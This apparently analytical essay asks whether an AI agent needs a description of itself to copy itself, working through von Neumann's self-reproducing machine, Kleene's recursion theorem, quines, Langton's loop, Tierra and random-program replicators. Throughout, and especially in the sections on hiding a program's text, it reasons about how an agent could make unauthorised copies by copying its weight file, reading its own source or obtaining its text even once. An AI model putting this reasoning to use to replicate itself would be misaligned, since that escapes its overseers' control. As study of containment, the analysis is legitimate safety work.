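# Does a self-copying AI agent need a description of itself, and would withholding it limit replication?

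## Von Neumann's constructor and the parts of an AI agent

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the first rigorous account of how such a machine could work. His design has three working parts and a written description of those parts. The machine follows the description to build a second machine, then copies the description and puts the copy into the new machine. Biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells, where DNA carries the genetic instructions, ribosomes build from them, and DNA polymerase copies them (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

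Von Neumann's design is relevant to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out on a computer. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an agent with access to a file system could copy the file that holds its model and start a second instance. If an agent needs a description of itself to reproduce, as von Neumann's machine does, then withholding that description would prevent unauthorised copies. But the description is hard to locate. A language model's abilities depend on its weights, which are learned numbers, often billions of them, and Hintze notes that a model normally cannot read its own weights. Either the description is somewhere else, or the agent can copy itself without one.

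Von Neumann's two main texts on the subject are *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he read at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, and *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book published posthumously in 1966. Arthur Burks edited the book from five 1949 lectures and an unfinished manuscript of 1952–53, and worked out the missing end of the design himself. In the 1949 lectures, Φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, a passive record from which a suitable constructor can build X.

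### A plan that would have to contain itself

Experience with machines suggests that none could reproduce itself, since a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes. Von Neumann's explanation was that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, along with rules for building it. A machine that copies itself would therefore have to contain a plan of itself. Because that plan is part of the machine, a complete plan would have to include a plan of itself, which would have to include another plan, and so on without end.

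In his manuscript of 1952–53, von Neumann calculated how much space a machine's description would take. His machines occupy an endless grid of square cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. To describe a machine that fills a rectangle of α by β cells, he listed six numbers for its position and dimensions, then one number for the state of each cell, with commas between the numbers and a period at the end. The description takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells, while the machine itself has αβ. A machine 100 cells square, for example, has 10,000 cells, and its description needs at least 20,012. A description in this code can therefore never fit inside the machine it describes. Other codes might be more compact, but von Neumann knew of none that overcame the problem directly.

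Von Neumann avoided the regress by leaving the description out of itself. Φ(A+B+C) describes only the three working parts, A, B and C. The new machine also needs its own Φ(A+B+C), which it gets by duplication, so Φ(A+B+C) doesn't have to describe itself. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a text of any length, and von Neumann identified this copying as the step that overcomes the rule that a maker must exceed what it makes. The machine thus uses the text twice, interpreting it once as instructions and copying it once as a row of marks. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, also credits this double use with removing the regress. Computer programs that print their own text use the same method, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene underlies both.

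### One cycle of reproduction

The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies. The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it; the 1948 lecture compares it to the office machine that reads a punched tape and punches a second one. The controller, C, starts A and B in the right order. The cycle begins with Φ(A+B+C) inserted in the machine A+B+C. In the 1948 lecture, the steps are as follows.

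1. C switches on A. A reads Φ(A+B+C) and builds a new A+B+C out of loose parts. The new machine has a place for a description, still empty.
2. C switches on B, which makes a second Φ(A+B+C).
3. C inserts the second description into the empty place.
4. C separates the new machine from the old one and turns it loose.

Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, writes the steps as reactions. For any machine X that A is able to build:

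A + Φ(X) → A + Φ(X) + X

B + Φ(X) → B + 2Φ(X)

(A+B+C) + Φ(X) → {(A+B+C) + Φ(X)} + {X + Φ(X)}

Now choose A+B+C for X, and the last line has one complete machine on the left and two identical ones on the right.

In both texts, von Neumann explained why the substitution is not circular, even though the machine seems to be part of its own definition. He defined A and B before mentioning any particular X, and defined C in terms that hold for every X, so he could then choose an X made up of A, B and C. The machine also exists before anyone writes its description, and inserting the description does not alter the machine.

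Building and copying can happen in either order. In the 1949 lectures, copying comes first. The copier, B, turns one description into two, and the constructor, A, uses up one of them as it builds. Burks found that this leaves the parent without a description, so only the offspring can reproduce. If B makes three copies, both machines end up with a description.

Sayama adds the condition that A must be able to build A+B+C itself, which he calls "by no means trivial". Von Neumann met this condition on his grid by having A build only machines at rest, which a separate signal then starts. The complexity theorist Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thinks this restriction obscured how hard the condition can be to meet elsewhere.

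The apparatus can be small. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) implements the scheme in a network of simple threshold neurons, the idealised nerve cells that von Neumann also used. Its program has 27 instructions. Twenty decode a recipe into the text it stands for, one rewinds the tape, and six copy the recipe. Given a recipe for its own network and memory, the program outputs exactly the text that the next network starts from, and every later generation is identical.

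Von Neumann then added a fourth part, D, which can be any device and plays no role in reproduction. The description becomes Φ(A+B+C+D), and each offspring includes a D. If a random accident alters one mark in the part of the description that covers D, A reads the altered text and builds a different device, D′. B copies the altered text too, so the offspring and all its descendants carry the description of D′. An accident in the part that covers A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. Damage to D itself, rather than to its description, is not inherited, because no step in the cycle writes changes in the machine's body back into the description. Von Neumann saw the resemblance to genetics and made inheritance of altered descriptions part of what he meant by self-reproduction. This let him exclude crystals, which also make more of themselves as they grow.

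### What the surroundings supply

Von Neumann's machine floats in a reservoir with a practically unlimited stock of elementary parts, which the constructor only picks up and joins. Burks reconstructed the list of parts from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak in June 1948: four parts that produce, pass on or combine signals, a rigid girder, a part that welds, a part that cuts, and a muscle that contracts. Von Neumann left energy for a later version, perhaps with a battery as another part. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the machine also cannot repair itself, so damage from outside would easily stop it.

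How much of self-replication is left to explain depends on what parts the machine is built from. Von Neumann warned that if each part can already do most of what a living thing does, the problem has been defined away. If the parts are single atoms, the details of physics and chemistry overwhelm the inquiry. He wanted parts somewhere in between, and admitted that only common sense could decide how complex they should be.

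Dependence on surroundings is clearer in software, because a computer is a reservoir of very large parts. Even copying a file requires an operating system with a copy command, which the file does not contain. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, take this as a reason to doubt that the file reproduces *itself*. Hintze concludes instead that such dependence is compatible with self-reproduction, since no known organism builds itself without help: people need amino acids that they cannot make, and a virus relies on its host's whole metabolism. By that standard, a replicator may depend on its surroundings to any degree. Hintze's usage seems more workable, since the stricter one would also disqualify von Neumann's machine, which depends on its stock of parts and on the physics that moves them. Under Hintze's usage, however, "this agent replicates"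 always includes an unstated assumption about what the computer around it provides.

### Why the description lies still

A machine might copy itself without a description by inspecting itself part by part and building what it finds. Von Neumann considered this in 1949. He imagined a tool that searches an object, lists its parts and connections, and then builds a duplicate, and he remarked that one could simply give the tool itself to copy. At that stage, he objected that this method was inconvenient. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the search has already covered. A description is easier to search because it is a chain with a beginning and an end.

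By the time of the manuscript, von Neumann had a better reason for copying from a description. To learn the state of a part, the copier has to stimulate it and observe the response. In a working machine, this may set off activity that spreads to other regions and changes them before the copier reaches them. The copy would then match no state that the original was ever in. A description avoids this problem because it consists of parts that von Neumann called quasi-quiescent, which don't change when probed or change too little to matter. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, a design for software agents modelled on von Neumann's machine, requires only that the description remain unchanged during copying, which is enough.

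Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which he and Renato Nobili got running on a slightly extended grid in 1994. Reading a mark on its tape destroys the mark, so the reading head writes it back before moving on. This is harmless because the tape is passive, so the effect of reading it is known in advance and stays in one cell. Reading a running machine the same way would have effects that could not be known in advance and would spread beyond the cell being read.

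Von Neumann also suspected a deeper obstacle to self-inspection, which means copying by examining one's own structure without a description prepared beforehand. He thought it would probably lead to logical paradoxes like those that arise from trying to list all of a language's definitions within that language. He hedged this claim with "very likely" and "probably", and did not prove it. Later replicators that work by self-inspection test the claim.

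The argument from disturbance is weaker for a program stored on a disk, because reading a file does not change it, and a language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while the model runs. The argument still applies to the parts of a running agent that do change, such as the text it is processing and any notes it keeps.

### A sufficient design, and a generous one

Von Neumann's main interest was in machines complex enough to deal with hard scientific and engineering problems, and *From Idea to Reality* presents reproduction and evolution as his means of getting them. He was puzzled that organisms have grown more complex over time while machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves. He proposed that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can produce only less complex machines, while one above that minimum can produce machines as complex as itself or more so. He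 guessed that the minimum was in the millions for parts as simple as his, but said he had no good estimate. Complexity could grow through the payload D, because a longer description of D yields a more capable machine while A, B and C stay the same.

For that purpose he needed a constructor that can build practically anything. Replication alone requires far less. McMullin calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself, and Pesavento points out that von Neumann left open how little organization self-reproduction needs. Christopher Langton later showed that a pattern can reproduce without being a universal constructor. Von Neumann wrote at the start of the manuscript that he would establish that certain constructions exist but could not prove that they were optimal or that his assumptions were minimal.

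Von Neumann proved that a machine with a description of itself can reproduce and pass on improvements, but he did not prove that it needs the description to do so. The claim that hiding a description would stop replication therefore needs other support, either from mathematics or from what actual replicators do.

### The parts of an AI agent

It also requires a clear idea of what an AI agent's description would be, and an agent is made up of quite different parts.

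The core of an AI agent is its model, a large network of simple arithmetic operations whose weights determine what answers it gives. When the model is not running, its weights are stored on disk as a weight file, which any ordinary program can copy without interpreting it. Even a small model has a large weight file. Qwen3-0.6B, which Hintze counts among the smallest pre-trained language models, has about 600 million weights, so at two bytes each its file is about 1.2 gigabytes.

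A weight file does nothing until an inference engine loads it. The engine is the software that does the network's arithmetic, taking in text and producing more text a fragment at a time. One engine can run many different models.

A model only outputs text, so it needs a harness to move files or send messages. The harness is the code, prompts and tools that give the model its task, read its output and turn some of that output into actions. An agent is a model and its harness running on an inference engine. Zhang and colleagues divide agents into four layers that researchers have tried to let agents modify: the prompt and context, stored memories and skills, the weights, and the "scaffolding" code that connects the other three. All of these except the weights belong to the harness.

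Agents run on hardware they don't make, including processors, memory, disks, a network connection and a supply of electricity. According to Xie, this kind of software needs only three services from its host: running programs, storing data, and sending and receiving messages. The operating system also provides ready-made commands, including the one that copies files.

### Four things that "self-description" could mean

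The phrase "a description of the agent" could mean any of four things, and an argument that switches between them will go wrong.

One candidate for the description is the weight file. It is passive, and it describes the model exactly and completely, but it is an incomplete description of the agent because it contains neither the harness nor the engine. It is also an odd description, because von Neumann's tape is a different kind of object from the machine it describes, whereas the engine loads and uses the same numbers that the weight file stores. The file could equally be called the model itself when it isn't running.

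The text of the harness is a description in a more everyday sense, because it consists of instructions and program code that a person can read. It is normally tiny compared with the weights. The model receives part of it, the prompt, as input whenever the agent works. In Xie's design, the harness also contains an explicit blueprint of the agent's own components, as text that the language model can read and write.

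An agent may also hold a pointer, which is a name, path or address it can use to fetch a description it does not hold. In Xie's design, the language model runs elsewhere, and a component of the agent calls it over a network. The blueprint includes the program that makes the call, so an offspring inherits a way of reaching the model but none of its weights. It can use the model only as long as someone keeps the remote service open. Similarly, von Neumann said in the 1948 lecture that a natural gene probably does not contain a full description of what it helps to build, only "general pointers, general cues". He explained a year later that cues are enough for a gene because it acts inside an organism that already exists.

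The remaining candidate is the model's self-knowledge, meaning what it can report about itself from its own weights, without reading a file. For example, a model may give its name or its maker, or predict how it would answer a question. These reports come from training and may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues review the experiments and conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection". They list the models' incomplete access to their own workings among the likely causes. Most people would still think of this sense first, because in a person self-knowledge and access to oneself tend to go together.

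An AI agent's knowledge of its parts can be separate from its access to them. An agent that rents its model from a company over the internet can hold all of its harness text and a working pointer to the model, while the weight file stays on the company's machines. Another agent may run on a computer that keeps the weight file in an open folder, yet its model may be unable to state a single number in that file.

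## What the theorems on self-reference require

A program's text is a complete description of the program, so a simple test of self-description is whether a program can print its own text with no input and no file to read. Some programs can. Programmers call them quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that every ordinary programming language has at least one. The theorem does not show that every replicator must work this way.

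### A quine in one line

The following line of Python prints its own source code. It is a compact variant of an example in *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes from the University of Waterloo.

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first statement stores the text between the quotation marks under the name c. The second statement fills in that text and prints the result. When a % sign stands between a text and a value, Python treats the text as a template and copies it out, replacing %r with the value in quotation marks and %% with a single %. In c % c, the template and the value are both c. Python therefore prints `c = `, then the whole of c in quotation marks, then `; print(c % c)`. Together these make up the original line.

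The description is the text stored in c. It describes everything in the line except itself, and has only the characters %r where its own text belongs. Zhang and colleagues match the expression c % c to von Neumann's constructor (A), the code %r to his copier (B), and the print command to his controller (C). The match is loose, because %r only marks a place in the template and Python's formatting routine does both the building and the copying. But Python does use the text in the same two ways that von Neumann's machine uses its tape, interpreting it on the left of the % sign and copying it without interpretation on the right.

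The description takes up 21 of the line's 41 characters. Zhang and colleagues point out that every new function in such a program costs double, since it has to appear both in the working part and in the description. This is true of code but not of passive data, as a slightly longer quine shows:

```
w = 'DATA'; c = 'w = %r; c = %r; print(c %% (w, c))'; print(c % (w, c))
```

Any text of any length could replace the word DATA, and the line would still print itself while containing that text only once. A language model's weights are data of this kind, so a quine carrying a small model's 1.2 gigabytes of weights could copy them as they are and would have to describe only its own code.

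A quine prints its own code and stops. Sayama considers this a fundamental difference from von Neumann's machine, whose offspring is active and starts building too. On a computer, the difference is small because the printed code becomes active as soon as something runs it. Tarjan (2012) remarks in *Recursion Theorem* that a machine that produces its own description can be turned into one that reproduces.

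### Kleene's second recursion theorem

Kleene published the theorem in 1938, ten years before von Neumann's Hixon lecture. To state it, write run(p, x) for whatever program p produces when it runs on input x. A function is computable if some program computes it, and total if it gives a result for every input. Now take any total computable function f that turns program texts into texts. It might add a line at the end, or replace every 1 with a 2. By the theorem, there is a program e such that, for every x,

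run(e, x) = run(f(e), x)

The equals sign means that both sides finish with the same result or neither finishes. A text that is not a valid program counts as one that never finishes. So for any way f rewrites programs, at least one program behaves the same after f rewrites it. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) credits this version to the logician Hartley Rogers and derives it from Kleene's version.

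The proof is short. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, it has three steps.

1. For any text u, let d(u) be the text of the following program: "On input x, run u on its own text. If the result is a text w, run w on x." In symbols, run(d(u), x) = run(run(u, u), x). Writing d(u) only requires inserting u into a fixed template, so d is computable and always gives a result, even if u itself never finishes.
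2. Applying d and then f is also computable, so some program v does it: run(v, u) = f(d(u)) for every u.
3. Let e = d(v). Then run(e, x) = run(d(v), x) = run(run(v, v), x) = run(f(d(v)), x) = run(f(e), x).

Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, the cases where a program runs on its own text lie along the diagonal. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky shows that the same construction underlies Russell's paradox and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It leads to a contradiction when some operation changes everything, as "not" changes every truth value. No computable rewriting changes the behaviour of every program, so here the construction produces a working program instead. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't create a contradiction, which bears on von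 Neumann's suspicion that a machine inspecting itself would run into paradoxes.

Yanofsky derives self-reproduction in a few lines. Let f(y) be the text of a program that ignores its input and prints y. Since f is total and computable, the theorem gives a program e such that run(e, x) = run(f(e), x) = e for every input x. So e is a quine, a program that prints its own text. The texts e and f(e) may differ, because the theorem guarantees only that the two programs do the same thing. Zhang and colleagues get von Neumann's machine instead by letting f(y) be a program that builds the machine described by y.

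Kleene's own version is easier to use. For every program p with two inputs, there is a program e such that run(e, y) equals the result of running p on the pair (e, y). In effect, e does what p does when given e's own text as code and y as data. Course notes from the University of Toronto present this as an extra instruction, GetSelf, that programmers may use freely. In their example, a program for computing factorials outputs 1 when given 0. Given a larger x, it calls GetSelf, runs the text it receives on x − 1, and multiplies the result by x. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Turing machines, the simple idealised computers used in much of the theory, have no built-in way for a program to call itself. The theorem provides one, and it holds for any programming language that meets a few basic conditions.

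GetSelf uses the quine's method rather than reading a file. The finished program contains a description of its other parts and computes the rest of the description.

### Machines that compute the missing part

In the 1960s, the computer scientists C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher worked out what this requires of an actual machine. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which considers a self-replicating factory on the Moon, describes their approach in its section *Theoretical Background*. The machine starts with no description of itself in memory. When triggered, fixed circuits in the machine write a description of the rest of the machine into memory. The machine then derives a description of those circuits from what they wrote, adds it to the first description, and can then reproduce by von Neumann's method.

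The inference is possible because the circuits are simple. Moss's *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* uses the same plan in a tiny programming language, where it is easy to follow. The language has two symbols, 1 and #, and five kinds of instruction. The instruction 1# writes a 1 into the main register, a storage place for text, and 1## writes a #. One can reconstruct a program made up only of writing instructions symbol by symbol from its output. If the register was empty and now contains 1##, such a program must have been 1#, 1##, 1##.

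Moss builds a program called *diag* that does this. Given a text x, *diag* outputs the instructions for writing x, followed by x. Running *diag* on its own text gives a program called *self*, which consists of the instructions for writing *diag*, followed by *diag*. When *self* runs, its first half writes the text of *diag* into the register. Its second half, which is *diag*, reconstructs the instructions that wrote that text and puts them in front of it, so the register then contains all of *self*. Moss's rough English version of *diag* is "write the instructions to write what you see before it".

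Lee's and Thatcher's machines count against one simple way of withholding a self-description, which is to keep it out of the agent's memory. Searching such a machine's memory before it started would turn up nothing, because the information is in the wiring. Freitas and Merkle conclude that a description may be in hardware that the machine cannot read directly. They also describe an example from the computer scientist John Case, in which a transparent robot looks in a mirror, writes what it sees on a blackboard, and builds a copy from the blackboard. The full description exists only outside the robot, so the robot never has to contain a plan that contains itself.

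But the machines do not show that a system can generally work out its own hidden parts. *Diag* reconstructs the first half of *self* correctly only because Moss decided in advance that this half would contain only instructions that write text. Without that guarantee, the text in the register would not be enough to identify the first half, because many other programs, some with detours or useless steps, would have left the same text there.

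A self-describing machine doesn't need to be large either. Margenstern and Rogozhin (1998) report in *Some small self-describing Turing machines* that Thatcher's machine had 2,532 instructions. Their own machines have between 206 and 275, depending on the encoding.

### Copying without self-reference

Kleene's theorem guarantees that, for any task, some program performs it with access to its own text. Most programs that perform the task have no such access. The Python program `print('hello')`, for example, only ever prints one word. A programmer could write a version that also prints its own source, but that would be a different program, and the programmer would need the text of the original to write it.

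A program can be copied without producing its own text, though the theorem does not establish this either. An operating system's copy command duplicates `print('hello')` as readily as a quine. In von Neumann's terms, the operating system supplies the copier (B), so a program that can call it does not need its own.

A program that can read its own source file has no use for the quine's method either. This one also prints itself:

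```
print(open(__file__).read())
```

The program uses `__file__`, the location of the file Python is running, to read that file and print its contents. It contains a pointer to its code but no description of it. Enthusiasts count this as cheating because a quine isn't allowed to read anything. For replication, it is the better method. The same 28 characters, added to a program of a million lines, would print all million, whereas a quine would need a description of every line. Unlike a quine, though, the program fails if someone makes its file unreadable.

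A program may not even need to read a file to copy itself. Some calculator languages display the value of a program's last line, so the single digit 1 is a program that prints itself. It has no separate description of itself, and the calculator does the printing.

### A theorem of necessity

Zhang and colleagues do offer a theorem about what is necessary. Their subject is self-improvement, and their Theorem A2 concerns finite systems that can rewrite themselves. It rests on three further conditions:

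- *Self-containment.* Nothing outside the system supplies it with any part of its source text.
- *Directedness.* The system computes each change itself, from its current source and any outside inputs. This excludes random damage and edits by someone else.
- *Completeness.* For every region of its source and every possible content, the system can write that content there and leave the other regions unchanged, and the resulting system can do the same.

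They conclude that any system that meets these conditions has the structure of a quine: a working body, a description from which the whole body can be recovered, and an interpreter that expands the description.

The proof starts with an edit that changes nothing. The new text is then identical to the old one, so a system that can produce it can produce its entire source. But a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, which is the point behind von Neumann's regress. Since nothing outside the system supplies the text, the system must store a description of it in some other form and expand that description into the full text.

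The argument has gaps. No system can satisfy the completeness condition if it is read literally, because a system that fills its own interpreter with blanks can't make any further changes. Counting only edits that leave a working system easily fixes this, and the edit that changes nothing still counts. A more serious problem is that a program can change one character of a stored text without reading the rest. Such a program can make the edit that changes nothing by doing nothing, which doesn't show that it can produce its whole source. The proof works only if the system writes out each new version in full, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' model. They also list the system's current source among the data it can draw on, which comes close to assuming the access that the theorem is meant to establish.

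Even if the theorem is sound, most of its conditions do not apply to copying. An agent can copy its harness and weight file without being able to change either. It also does not have to work out an edit, since the copy command is the same whatever the file contains.

Self-containment also fails for almost any agent in use. An agent that runs on an operating system can get its own files from it if the permissions allow. Zhang and colleagues accept that "no reflective structure is needed" if the environment gives a system its own code, for example through a special hardware instruction or an operator who feeds a model its weights. They object that such a system is not improving itself autonomously. That may be a fair point about self-improvement, but it matters little for unauthorised copying, because a copy works just as well if the operating system helped to make it.

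The second half of the proof does carry over to copying, because a copy is an edit that changes nothing. A self-contained system that writes out its complete text must be able to generate that text from what it already holds. An agent would therefore need a self-description to copy itself only if it were self-contained, for example because it had no access to its files. An agent with a readable file and a copy command would not need one.

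### Hiding a program's text

Hiding a program's text does not rule out self-reproduction in general. Kleene's theorem shows that for every program there is another that does the same thing and can also print its own text on request. Making the second program's source file unreadable doesn't prevent this, because the program never opens the file.

A particular program, however, may have no way to recover its own text if someone has hidden it. It can't deduce the text from its behaviour, because infinitely many texts produce the same behaviour. Adding a comment or a useless step, for example, changes a program's text but not what it does. Unless its designer built in a description, or a guarantee like the one in Moss's program, such a program can't make an exact copy of itself on its own. It might still write a different program that does the same job, and another program with access to the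 file could copy the original.

The description also has to stay secret at all times. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* treats Kleene's theorem as a procedure that converts a program into a self-referring version, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a single procedure of this kind works in every case. If a program that can write and start other programs obtains its own text even once, it can produce a successor that carries a description of itself. Hiding the file afterwards does not affect that successor or its descendants. A rule against this in the program's own code would not be a secure safeguard if the program can rewrite all of its code. Zhang and colleagues prove as a corollary that only something outside such a program, and that the program cannot change, can enforce a rule unconditionally.

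No test can determine for every program whether it replicates itself. Sayama recounts a proof by Fred Cohen, a computer scientist who studied computer viruses. Suppose such a test existed. One could then write a program that applies the test to its own text, which Kleene's theorem makes available to it, and replicates exactly when the test classifies it as non-replicating. The test would be wrong about that program. As Sayama notes, the same argument works for almost any behaviour, and it does not rule out determining whether a particular program replicates.

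Even there, looking for programs that print themselves would miss some forms of replication. One of Moss's exercises is to write two different programs that print each other. Neither prints its own text, but if something runs each output in turn, both programs reappear indefinitely.

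## Artificial replicators with and without a stored description

Kleene's theorem guarantees that some programs can print their own text, but not that a replicator must be one of them. Since the 1970s, researchers have also studied what copying requires by building replicators with parts left out, mostly in simulation. Some of these replicators lack a universal constructor, and others have no description of themselves before copying begins.

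### Langton's loop

Von Neumann asked what organization is sufficient for self-reproduction, while Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, asked what organization is necessary. Both used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at the same time, each based on its own state and its neighbours' states.

Some cases of self-replication are trivial. On some grids, a single "on" cell soon becomes five isolated "on" cells, but only because the grid's rules multiply whatever is there. Researchers had excluded such cases by requiring a replicator to be capable of universal construction, the ability to build arbitrary structures. Langton objected that this would also exclude every living thing, since nobody had shown that any organism has this ability. He proposed a weaker requirement, that the replicator itself direct most of the copying and use its stored information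 both as instructions to execute and as data to copy.

His own replicator is a square loop with an arm at one corner. Signals circulate in a channel one cell wide, between two walls. Sipper and Reggia (2001), in *Go Forth and Replicate*, count 86 cells, compared with tens of thousands for von Neumann's machine. Six of the program's eight signals each lengthen the arm by one cell, and the other two together make it turn left. Where the arm meets the loop, every signal splits into two copies. One continues around the loop, and the other travels down the arm and takes effect at the tip.

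Each circuit of the signals builds one side and one corner of a new loop. After four circuits the arm runs into itself and closes the square, with a set of signals already circulating inside. The collision produces two new signals. One pulls the connecting arm back into the parent, and the other starts an arm on the offspring. After 151 steps, an exact copy of the original loop lies next to it.

In von Neumann's code, a description takes up more than twice as much space as the machine it describes. Langton's description fits inside his machine, a square loop, because the four sides are identical and the loop needs instructions for only one. These instructions were still too long at first because Langton had started from Edgar Codd's simplified version of von Neumann's machine, in which it took six cells of stored signals to extend a path by one cell. Langton made the loop smaller partly by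 moving some of its work into the rules of the grid, which he changed so that shorter signals did more. The new signals were individually more powerful but less general as a set.

The loop shows that a replicator doesn't need a universal constructor. The loop still has a description, but an active one. Langton points out that von Neumann's machine has an active interpreter that reads a static tape, whereas in the loop moving instructions act on a body that does very little. Copying the instructions still doesn't disturb them, because the signals keep their order as they move and splitting one does not affect the rest.

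### Laing's self-inspecting machines

In the 1970s, Richard Laing designed machines that copy themselves by self-inspection, without the paradoxes von Neumann suspected this would cause. Freitas and Merkle describe the machines as strings of simple components that slide along one another and exchange signals. In one design, the string has four segments: a toolmaker, a destroyer, an optional payload and a general-purpose constructor.

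1. The toolmaker builds four temporary machines: an analyzer, an inferrer, a second constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyzer moves along the original string and identifies each component. The inferrer uses the results to direct the second constructor, which builds an emitter.
3. The emitter writes out a description of the original string.
4. The second destroyer removes the emitter, and the original destroyer then removes the temporary machines.
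5. The general-purpose constructor builds a new string from the description, and the original destroyer removes the description.

This sequence avoids the problem von Neumann feared, that probing a working machine would disturb it. The original string does nothing from the time the toolmaker finishes until the destroyer clears the tools away, so the analyzer reads a machine at rest. Freitas and Merkle note that self-inspection becomes harder when a system can't come to rest, and as systems grow more complex.

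Another old objection is that the inspecting part can't inspect itself. NASA's *Theoretical Background* suggests giving the machine several inspecting organs that share the work. Laing's design avoids the problem because the analyzer isn't part of the offspring, so nothing has to inspect it. The analyzer does inspect the toolmaker, which builds a new analyzer in each generation, so the machine has a built-in plan for its tools but not for itself.

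Self-inspection also requires an environment in which one machine can read another. Von Neumann's grid doesn't allow this because, according to *Theoretical Background*, a machine there cannot determine the state of an arbitrary cell it encounters. Laing had to devise a different world, with components that an analyzer can identify on contact.

Freitas and Merkle report that Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian tested self-inspection by building a transistor circuit from LEGO-based parts that stored no instructions for its own assembly. The circuit received commands based on observations of how its parts were arranged, then drove a robotic system that built a replica. The robotic system didn't reproduce, so the circuit depended on it much as a file depends on an operating system. Freitas and Merkle also quote a sceptic, Friedman, who thinks self-inspection is practical where a machine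 can identify parts by reading a serial number, but can't see how sensors would reach the inside of a densely packed molecular machine.

### Shapes that generate their own instructions

In 1996, Kenichi Morita and Katsunobu Imai combined Langton's circulating signals with self-inspection. *3次元可逆自己増殖セルオートマトンについて* (Hori, Imai and Morita, 1999) explains the original two-dimensional version and extends it to three dimensions.

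Their simplest replicator is a "worm", a wire with a head and a tail. At the tail, the rules of the grid turn the worm's shape into commands. A straight piece produces the command AA, a left turn produces AB, and a right turn produces AC. The tail then shortens by one cell. The command travels along the body to the head, which carries it out by growing straight ahead, left or right. The worm crawls forward as its shape is continually turned into commands and back into shape. With an added command for branching, it keeps producing copies as long as it doesn't run into itself.

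The grid is reversible, meaning every arrangement of cells has at most one possible predecessor. Signals can't appear or vanish freely on such a grid, so a worm could not erase a used description as Laing's machine does. Instead, it uses up each command in rebuilding the shape the command came from.

Langton's loop has to be square, or at least rectangular, for its short program to work, but a worm can have almost any shape because it inspects itself, so nobody has to write a program for it in advance. In the three-dimensional version, a single loop can even produce a chain of interlinked loops. In exchange for this flexibility, the rules have to do much of the encoding, and the two-dimensional grid has 765 of them.

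### Tierra

Computer programs can inspect themselves much more easily, because their instructions are stored in memory as numbers. The ecologist Thomas Ray used this in Tierra (1991), a simulation in which programs written in a simple machine code share one memory and compete for space and processor time.

Ray wrote the first program, the "ancestor", by hand. It is 80 instructions long and contains no second copy of its text in any form. It begins and ends with marker patterns made of instructions that do nothing. To reproduce, it searches memory for both patterns and subtracts their addresses to find its length. It then requests a free block of that size, copies its instructions there one by one, and starts the copy as a separate program. The copying loop would duplicate anything between the markers.

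This resembles the Python program that prints itself by reading its own source file. The markers serve as a pointer, and the program's working text replaces a description.

Random errors in Tierra sometimes change the copies, and some of the altered programs leave descendants. Among them Ray found programs he called parasites, which "co-opt the self-replication code of other organisms", as Sipper and Reggia put it. An early parasite, only 45 instructions long, could find its own beginning and end but had lost the copying loop, so it ran a neighbour's loop. A replicator can therefore do without its own copier (B) as well as a separate description, if it finds a copier nearby.

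### Replicators from random programs

Ray designed his ancestor program to copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without being designed. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands in a very small programming language, and most of the others do nothing. The commands move two heads along the text, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, and repeat a passage.

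In each round, the simulation joins programs end to end in random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program, and then separates the halves. A program can overwrite itself and its partner as it runs, but the simulation does not reward copying.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One typical replicator, which holds no separate record of its text, is a short loop that copies itself one byte at a time into its partner's half. Its two heads move in opposite directions, so it writes the copy backwards, but the copy matches the original because the program is a palindrome.

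Few of the replicators seem to have been present at the start, since only 3 runs in 1,000 showed a takeover within 128 rounds. When the researchers planted a handwritten replicator, 22% of runs did. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation as with it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

That explanation has not held up. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up by a Google team that includes some of the same researchers, point out that the earlier study could detect a replicator only once it had spread. They developed a direct test, which runs a program through five successive copyings beside random partners and scores how many of its 64 bytes persist. With this test they could measure how many programs each method had to try, on average, before the first replicator appeared:

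| Method | Programs tried |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, each byte with an even chance of being a command | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte for the number 64 counted among the commands | 94,000 |

The last adjustment helps because a program can use the number 64 to set its heads exactly one program length apart. With a suitable mix of bytes, replicators arise faster by chance than through interaction, but interaction is still necessary for them to spread. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from combining fragments that had already been copied, replicators still appeared but did not take over the soup.

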